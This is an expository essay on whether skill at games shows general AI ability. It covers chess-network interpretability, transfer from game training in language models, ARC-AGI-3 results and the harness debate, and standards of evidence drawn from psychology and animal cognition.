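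The normal network failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 general puzzles. The two recovery rates imply that in roughly 450 of these failures, or about two in five, an intermediate layer had ranked the right move first.

Caution usually works well in chess, and the final layer makes the engine more efficient in the puzzles that Leela solves. Leela was not explicitly trained to be cautious in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on those puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. These positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a preference that had worked well in other positions.

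Leela solves the forgotten puzzles when its normal search is on and has enough time. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the network gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the capture, so a search that tries the move soon reveals its value. KataGo's errors about surrounded rings were harder to correct because its network also misjudged the resulting positions.

Look-ahead therefore does not determine the choices of Leela's network reliably enough for the highest grade. It is one of several influences, and a tendency toward safe play can outweigh it in the positions where calculation matters most. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, although they tested the causes in only one. Bush and colleagues' experiments do not show how often the Sokoban agent abandons a good plan in the same way.

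### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess ideas that people might not have. They looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play its search selected from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it did not already appear in human games.

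Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

With only four players, practice or chance could explain part of the improvement. Still, the result is better evidence of what AlphaZero has learned about chess than a readable signal for king safety is. If the grandmasters learned from the examples, AlphaZero's network contains regularities that hold beyond the positions shown and can help a player who thinks quite differently. But the grandmasters had to use their own general ability to learn to turn a handful of examples into a usable idea.

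### Plans made of chess moves and box pushes

The Sokoban experiments show that training can give a model-free agent a planning process that nobody built in. OpenAI's 2018 suggestion that reinforcement learning can yield long-term planning was therefore reasonable, although no one has shown that this happened in OpenAI Five.

The planning mechanisms that researchers have found are each specific to one game. Leela's attention heads follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and the network stores information about a future move at the square where the piece will land. The Sokoban agent stores directions for pushing boxes at the squares of its grid. If the rule for knight moves changed, Leela's knight heads would still link squares according to the old rule, because the network's parameters stay fixed during play.

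Cruz found signs that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, rather than using an entirely separate method for each distance into the future. But these are all ordinary chess moves. None of these experiments gave a network new rules or a different goal and then looked for a plan that took them into account.

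## Whether game skill carries over to other tasks

The parts of Leela's network that track knight moves are useless outside chess. But a system might also learn something more general from a game, such as checking every option before choosing. If so, training on the game should also improve the system's performance on other tasks, an effect researchers call transfer.

### One method, many agents

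A general training method can produce good agents for many tasks even if each agent can do only one of them. It is easy to mistake a general method for a general agent after a famous win. AlphaZero's training method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network.

Similarly, OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand using Rapid, the system it had built to train its Dota agent, OpenAI Five. The controller learned to turn a block in simulation and then did so with a physical hand. OpenAI had reused the training software, not the agent. OpenAI's 2019 announcement used "transfer learning" to describe carrying OpenAI Five over from one version of Dota to the next, and "zero-shot transfer learning" to describe the agent's play alongside people. Both results were useful, but neither involved a task outside Dota.

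A general training method is evidence about what developers could build next, but it is no reason to expect AlphaZero's chess network to do anything except play chess. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, so it would probably work for another board game, and the robot hand was a reason to expect that reinforcement learning could succeed beyond games. But all of these tasks had a simulator and a clear measure of success, and OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience required "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

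### Chess skill and general ability in people

Even among people, skill at a game is a weak guide to other abilities. People still credit a human champion with general ability because, as Chollet argued, a person has to learn the game with abilities that are also useful elsewhere. Plaat writes that playing Go well takes years of training and "a considerable amount of intelligence".

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combines the results of earlier studies. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.22 with acquired knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6 per cent for a correlation of 0.24. If a player is two standard deviations better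 at chess than the average player, the best guess is that their fluid reasoning is 0.48 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.24), or about 7 points on an IQ scale.

The correlation was only 0.14 in samples of ranked players, which would reduce the guess to about 4 points. Part of the drop may arise because ranked players differ less from one another, which tends to lower any correlation. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability matters most among young or less skilled players. Surprisingly for a board game, chess skill also correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with visuospatial ability (0.13).

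People who reason well may learn chess faster or stay with it longer, so a correlation does not show that chess improves the mind. Studies of chess lessons in schools test this more directly. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 such studies, with 5,221 participants in total. On tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills, the chess pupils scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher than the others, which places the average chess pupil above about 63 per cent of the comparison group.

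Sala and Gobet (2017) point out in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* that most of these studies lacked an active control group, in which pupils take up some other new activity instead of carrying on as usual. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of chess from those of novelty, an enthusiastic instructor or teachers' expectations. Only one of the 24 studies had such a group, and it found no difference in perceptual and visuospatial skills between the chess pupils and the others.

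In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) found that better-designed experiments showed smaller effects for each of chess, music and working-memory training. They conclude that far transfer, which is transfer between loosely related areas, rarely occurs. Chess skill is therefore probably linked to general ability more because abler people become good at chess than because chess makes people abler.

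We cannot apply these human figures to a machine, because a correlation describes the population in which researchers measured it, in this case people who learn with similar brains and have at most a few decades to practise. Fast runners tend to be good jumpers because both skills depend on strong legs, but a car is faster than any runner and cannot jump. Similarly, the mechanisms through which reasoning ability helps people learn chess may have played no part in AlphaZero's training.

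### Language models that train on games

AlphaZero's chess network accepts only chess positions, so researchers cannot test it on algebra. A language model can receive a game, an algebra problem or a chemistry question as text, so researchers can train it on a game and test it on other tasks before and after that training.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and were rewarded only for winning. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores in per cent.

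| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. The last two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. In another control, Liu and colleagues replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Training against other language models helped less than self-play, and training against random moves made the model collapse. These controls show that the kind of game training matters, but they don't show whether games are better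 than other training material.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on the arcade game Snake and a rotation puzzle. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves, and in the puzzle it had to tell whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent on visual mathematics tests, from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry, from 54.9 to 81.7 on counting and arithmetic questions about scenes of blocks, and from 45.7 to 47.7 on college-level questions in several disciplines. General visual ability hardly changed. When the researchers trained the model to imitate correct Snake moves instead of rewarding it for finding them, its mathematics score fell by 9.7 points.

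Chess has been harder to teach in this way. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A strong chess network scored every move, so the models also got feedback on moves that weren't the best. All three stopped improving when they were solving 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles, compared with 66.5 per cent for a program rated 1800, the level of a good club player. First giving two of the models 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model did not help.

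Hwang and colleagues blame the models' lack of chess knowledge. None of the original models could write down the resulting position when given a position and up to five moves. The researchers did not test whether chess training had improved anything else.

### Games compared with other training material

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, compared training on games with training on logic, spatial and mathematics problems, which the SPIRAL study had not done. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games and added them to SPIRAL's three. Qwen3-32B played all of the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller models learned to imitate Qwen3-32B on the logic, spatial and mathematics problems, using the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 outside tests.

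| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | All 29 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the full set of games added 17.0 points and the non-game problems added 15.3. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the reasoning was about. Training on the games did give higher scores than training on the non-game problems for three of the four models. For Qwen3-4B-Base it also gave higher mathematics scores, although 43 per cent of the non-game problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic needed to score some of the new games may have helped. For Mistral-Nemo, however, training on the non-game problems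 gave a score 5.8 points higher than training on the games, and training on SPIRAL's games alone made the model slightly worse.

Self-play after this imitation stage added another 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. There was no matching stage of reinforcement learning on non-game problems to compare this gain with.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. They then tested the copies on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. The original model solved 56.0 per cent, the code-trained copy 59.0, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3 and the game-trained copy 63.5.

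The game-trained copy's 1.2-point lead over the mathematics-trained copy could reverse in a second run, because the researchers trained only one model in each condition. The mathematics-trained copy was also ahead when the models had to keep their answers short. The comparison may have favoured games, since the game tasks provided new situations throughout training while the mathematics problems stayed the same.

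### Better formatting

A model can lose marks by giving a correct answer in the wrong form, and training on almost any task with a fixed answer format might fix that. SPIRAL's results show signs of this. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than the 24.5 per cent won by a player who moved at random. It also won just 0.2 per cent of games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling a die. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6 per cent of Pig Dice games, as did an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training. Tic-tac-toe can hardly teach a model when to stop rolling a die, so the base model had probably failed to give usable answers.

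Answer formatting can also distort comparisons between models. Xie and colleagues report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. But on one of the two geometry tests, MM-Eureka scored 53.1 per cent, slightly more than the game-trained model. It scored only 3.8 per cent on the other, where the model it was built from had scored 45.6 per cent. Such a large drop on only one test looks more like a problem with answer formatting than a loss of geometrical ability.

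Formatting does not explain all of the gains, though. Xie and colleagues trained another copy on Snake with the same answer format but with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It averaged 49.4 per cent on the outside tests, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 with the correct moves. Li and colleagues kept the game prompts and answer format but removed the teacher's reasoning, and Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5 to 28.8 per cent. That control is less informative than it seems, because it also taught the model to answer without reasoning.

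### Longer reasoning

Training might also help by making a model write more before it answers. In the Snake experiments, the changes that raised scores also made responses longer, so length could account for part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed a correction that keeps self-play training stable, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the outside tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

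The game-trained model in GlyphBench improved while writing less, so longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Its average response fell from about 12,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 7,700. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 22.6 to 6.5 per cent, a larger change than the 7.4-point gain in accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore have come from finishing more answers within the limit. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this reduction does not explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

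*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's mathematics average rose from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent after it learned from game searches with moves ranked by value. Neither legal play nor longer reasoning produced such gains by itself.

### Abilities the model already had

Game training may mostly bring out abilities that a model acquired earlier from text. The best evidence is that Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, rose from 47.2 to 58.5 per cent after SPIRAL's training on games such as tic-tac-toe and poker. These games don't teach law or chemistry, so the model must have been making better use of what it already knew.

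The small amount of training needed is another sign. In the GameSmith experiments, about 1,000 game records produced nearly the whole gain, and more records of the same games added almost nothing. The chess results also fit, since reinforcement learning did little for models that started without the relevant knowledge.

Giving a model repeated attempts at a problem can help show whether training gave it a new ability or improved its use of one it already had. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that chance is 10 per cent for one attempt and 88 per cent for 20. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the original model should match the trained one when both get enough attempts.

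*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained through self-play on coding problems was still limited in this way by its base model. No comparable result with many attempts exists for the game-trained models described here. The wider question of whether reinforcement learning extends what models can do is still under debate, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

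The small gains of models that had already trained to reason are consistent with this explanation, but they may also have another cause. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, attributes its smaller gains on an instruction-tuned model to reduced room for improvement. That can't fully explain the mathematics results of GlyphBench's game-trained model, which scored 78.6 per cent on recent competition problems before training and 78.4 per cent afterwards, so it still had room to improve.

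If training on a game brings out an ability that a language model already had, that still counts as transfer and may be very useful. But the general ability then came from learning on a vast range of human text, and the game helped the model use it. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and the FTW agents were not trained on such text, so language models' gains are not evidence that these earlier systems had abilities that would carry over.

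### Where transfer fails

GlyphBench's game training also did not clearly improve the model's software engineering. Its success rate fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent on one set of programming tasks and rose from 8.0 to 8.9 per cent on another, and both changes could be due to chance. The model did improve on Reasoning Gym, which consists of short puzzles, some of them games.

Skill may not even carry over from one game to another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models that take images as input on one game at a time, then tested them on four games. The models improved mainly on the game they had practised, and training on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid of ice and holes, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. In single-step tasks, the strongest negative effects came from a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong on other tasks. KataGo's faulty judgement of rings of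 stones may have a similar cause.

Game scores can still be informative when models have broad training. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) compared 25 models on toy games and real-world visual reasoning tasks, and the models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. This correlation has the same limit as the human correlation with chess, because it applies to general-purpose models and not to a program trained on a single game. But showing these models one worked example from a game helped several of them reason about constraints in the real-world tasks, while consistently making them worse at perceiving fine detail.

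## Games the system has never met

A Go championship is hard to interpret because enough practice can produce skill without any general capacity. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving a system many games it has not practised and recording how quickly it learns to play each one well. This speed is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, whereas a match between champions measures peak skill at a single game.

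### Rules supplied at the start of play

This approach began with general game playing, a branch of AI research in which programs receive a game's rules only when they are about to play it. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) names Zillions of Games, released in 1998, as the first commercial example. It came with more than 300 board games and puzzles and could play others from a description of their rules. Stanford University ran an international contest for general game-playing programs from 2005 to 2016. The programs received each game's legal moves and goals in a formal logical language and had to choose their moves under strict time limits. Programmers could not prepare openings or train a network for a game they had not seen.

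ClunePlayer, the winner in 2005, analysed a game's rules to construct its own way of estimating who was ahead. CadiaPlayer, which won three times between 2007 and 2012, simulated games from the current position and chose moves that tended to lead to good results. A program like CadiaPlayer can do this in any game the language can describe, so it can plan in far more games than AlphaZero's chess program, although it would lose to AlphaZero at chess. But its programmers wrote the planning procedure, and it doesn't have to learn how a game works, because the rules it receives are a complete model of the game.

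### Rules the player must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 computer games that come without stated rules or goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

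One of the 25 public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out what the keys control, how to get through the maze, and what happens when they meet a guard. Nine of the 13 people who tried the game completed all nine levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring. If h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game, and a is the AI system's number, the system scores

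S = (h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the median. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. Suppose a system playing a six-level game matches people on three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or 33 per cent.

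Squaring the ratio means that blind trial and error scores poorly. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as it could. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Wide exploration can therefore raise the score somewhat, but a score near 100 per cent requires much more.

The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. On the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. A perfect score therefore requires playing much better than a typical person.

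### Eight months of scores

When the benchmark came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. The table shows how scores on the hidden games rose under two test setups.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
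| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores for the last three models. ARC Prize's *Results* reports the 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but a score that high presumably came from the adapter.

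Comparing 0.5 per cent with 100 per cent exaggerates the change, because the two models played under different conditions. On the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5 to about 80 per cent in eight months, which is still a very large gain. That setup also changed slightly. The original prompt began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." ARC Prize later reworded it to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

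### Credit for the model and for the software

The two setups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In the standard setup, the model loses its private reasoning after every move but keeps the notes it wrote and a limited record of the game. The adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the private reasoning and summarise the older parts of a long record instead of deleting them.

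OpenAI tested these features in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. They raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. Without them, the model had to work out the game again on every move. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 96.7 per cent with the adapter and no reasoning, compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard setup with maximum reasoning.

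The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the adapter with Astra's 99.9 per cent, because the adapter contains no information about the games. The model still had to discover the rules and find a way to win, and the adapter only let it remember what it had learned. The people in ARC Prize's study also remembered their earlier thoughts, so in this respect the comparison with humans is fairer with the adapter.

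The standard setup also requires a model to choose what to write down before it loses the rest. This is like doing a long calculation in which you forget your reasoning after every line and have to continue from your notes. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to do this. It also told OpenAI that a uniform setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The choice of setup affects which model looks best, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

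Other harnesses do add human ideas about how to play. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University, who had access to only three of the public games, built one that let a model search its history of the game by running code. On a variant of another game, tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the benefits of such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But the researchers had not seen tr87 either, so the results show that transfer is uneven rather than absent. The tr87 result also shows that the very low scores in March partly reflected the test conditions, since Opus 4.6 could solve most of that game with the right tools.

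Entrants in the foundation's public competition had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with an open-source model. The system tested guesses about the rules with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It did not train on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, not to any single component. The designer built in this methodical exploration, so the model deserves less credit for it than Astra does for its own approach.

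### Popular games rebuilt as tests

The ARC-AGI-3 games were built for a benchmark, whereas *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models on games that people invented for enjoyment. It argues that people create and pass on games that exercise abilities they need in life, from planning to dealing with other people. If so, a system that could learn any such game as well as a person would have the abilities that make up human general intelligence.

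They call the space of all these games the "Multiverse of Human Games" and weight each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to environments with short computer descriptions, many of which nobody would want to play. The human weighting avoids this but makes the measure depend on human taste. The link between games and life is also uncertain. Chess lessons seem to do little for other abilities, and people may enjoy a game without learning anything useful from it.

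To build the AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. They kept 100 popular, highly rated games that a language model judged suitable as short tests with a numerical score. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each game from its description, and automated tests looked for bugs. A person then played the new version and asked for changes until it worked well. The whole process took about half an hour per game. In a separate study, people rated the similarity of the rebuilt games' mechanics to the originals' at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

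Seven models and 106 people played the games. Each person played ten of them for two minutes each. The games paused every second so that the models could choose their next actions. The models also received a description of the game and could keep notes. The best model scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100. Every model made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games.

The best model's score of 8.5 reflects frequent failure as well as weak play, and does not mean that the model typically played 8.5 per cent as well as a person. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, and they counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that matched the median person, a score of 100, on half the games and failed completely on the other half would score √(100 × 1), or 10.

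Slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap, since the models did about as badly on games that required little coordination. They had most trouble with games that demanded memory, planning or learning how the game worked. All seven models date from 2025, before the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so these results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

In public tournaments such as Kaggle's Game Arena, general-purpose models play each other at games like chess. These models have not practised chess over millions of games as AlphaZero did, so strong play is better evidence of general ability. But chess is still familiar to them, because they were trained on thousands of books and articles about it. A tournament win also shows only that a model is better than its rivals, which may all play badly.

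### Why unfamiliar games support broader conclusions

A system without general capacities is much less likely to succeed at many unfamiliar games than to win at Go after enormous practice. Variety also matters, because fifty wins at Go may all depend on one way of judging positions, whereas the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test leading models have different rules and goals. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

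With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average, which it could not have done by trying everything until something worked.

Astra's notes provide some evidence of how it succeeded. In the game s5i5, players rotate coloured mechanisms and change their lengths by clicking on controls. Astra recorded where the controls were, how long each mechanism was, and which changes to make in what order. In tu93, with a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs to find routes through the maze, deal with guards and predict how patrols would move. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

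Astra planned in these games by working out the likely consequences of its actions and using them to choose what to do. Unlike AlphaGo and CadiaPlayer, it had to discover the rules first. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, was impressed by its ability to build models of a game. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is.

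### Preparation before the first encounter

A new game can still resemble what a model has seen in training. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to avoid similarities with existing games, but language models have read countless descriptions of mazes, guards and patrols. People bring similar knowledge to a new game, so a model's success still counts if it does the same. A high score shows that a model can combine familiar ideas in new ways, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a game based on ideas it had never encountered.

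Developers can also prepare a model for a particular benchmark by having it generate and solve millions of similar tasks, until few test questions are really new. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with two earlier grid-puzzle benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour for each number, though the prompt had not mentioned colours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* named targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes of Claude Opus 5's sudden improvement on ARC-AGI-3, which Anthropic had not explained.

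The foundation reduced this risk by making the hidden games harder than the public ones and basing them on different mechanics. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard. Memorising the public games would therefore not have produced a perfect score. Training on a large variety of invented games might have helped much more. If so, the model would still have learned to work out new games quickly, but this skill might be limited to small, turn-based puzzles on a grid.

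### What the choice of games leaves out

Both benchmarks select games that suit people. The ARC Prize Foundation revised or dropped games that too few people could complete, and the AI GameStore started with popular games. *momom2's Shortform* objects that ARC-AGI-3's scoring guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman play. The complaint about human scores was important in March, when people compared "100 per cent" for humans with less than 1 per cent for AI. It does not weaken Astra's result, because the median successful player is harder to beat than the average person.

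Counting only actions also favours AI systems, because a system can score well on efficiency even if it does a lot of computation before each move and uses far more resources than a person. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

It is also unclear whether perception or planning limits the scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more in ARC-AGI-3, since models receive each picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation cites Opus 4.6's success on tr87 as evidence that models can read the grids well enough. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score is poor evidence that a model cannot plan. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model has to see what is happening, learn the rules and choose useful actions to succeed.

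These games still test only part of what people mean by general ability. ARC-AGI-3 has no partners, so even a perfect score is not evidence that a system can cooperate. It also has no opponent who studies the system and looks for mistakes, which is how researchers discovered KataGo's weaknesses. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas many real tasks require people to decide what is worth doing and to cope with unplanned changes. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of human-level general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

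## Standards of evidence for inferring a general capacity

Even a perfect score on unfamiliar games needs interpretation, because nobody can observe planning, cooperation or understanding directly. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human intelligence, as do researchers who study the minds of animals, which cannot explain themselves. Both fields have developed rules for deciding what to infer from a test result, and these rules apply to game-playing programs with few changes.

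### Construct validity

A construct is an unobservable ability or trait that researchers want to measure, such as personality or reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the construct. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized the idea in 1955, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it applies directly to AI.

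A match against a champion measures skill at Go very well, since playing Go is the skill, but it is only a proxy for planning and has to be shown to be a good one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Measuring what Matters* about GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems used to test language models. They consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

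Bean and colleagues used a team of 29 experts to review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Psychologists check a test's validity partly by comparing it with other tests. Different tests of one ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and a test should not mainly reflect some other ability (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks, and they are just as useful for games. One Atari agent coped well with HackAtari's changes but not with a slight shift of the picture, so these two measures of flexibility do not converge.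 In Quake, the results of a mixed human-agent team fail the discriminant check as a measure of cooperation, because they improve with each player's skill whether or not the players cooperate.

A test can also be valid for people but not for machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, test-takers complete visual patterns, and people who do well tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that this link probably depends on people's similar minds and shared evolutionary history. Programs have scored well on IQ tests for decades without showing general intelligence.

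### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

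Most researchers now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Simplicity can also mean different things, and an explanation with fewer mental processes may require more evolutionary changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adds that the more modest explanation is not automatically the default. Anyone who prefers it has to give a reason, such as independent evidence for it.

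For game programs, it makes sense to test the modest explanation first. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, so we know before seeing a program play that it could have acquired habits like the dog's. But this explanation can be wrong, since the Sokoban agent also learned from rewards and came to plan. Knowing that a program learned only from rewards is therefore not enough to determine what it learned.

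Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, ask AI researchers to meet the standards of animal research when they use terms such as agency or theory of mind (the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others). They note that machine learning papers often use "understanding" without such care. They cite ToMnet, a network that learned by observing other agents and then passed a false-belief test, a traditional test of theory of mind. Psychologists would say that ToMnet predicted behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone, so its success showed that a system can pass the test without having the ability. Shevlin and Halina also warn that researchers can know how a machine works and still not know which psychological term fits it, because scientists disagree about what these abilities consist of in people.

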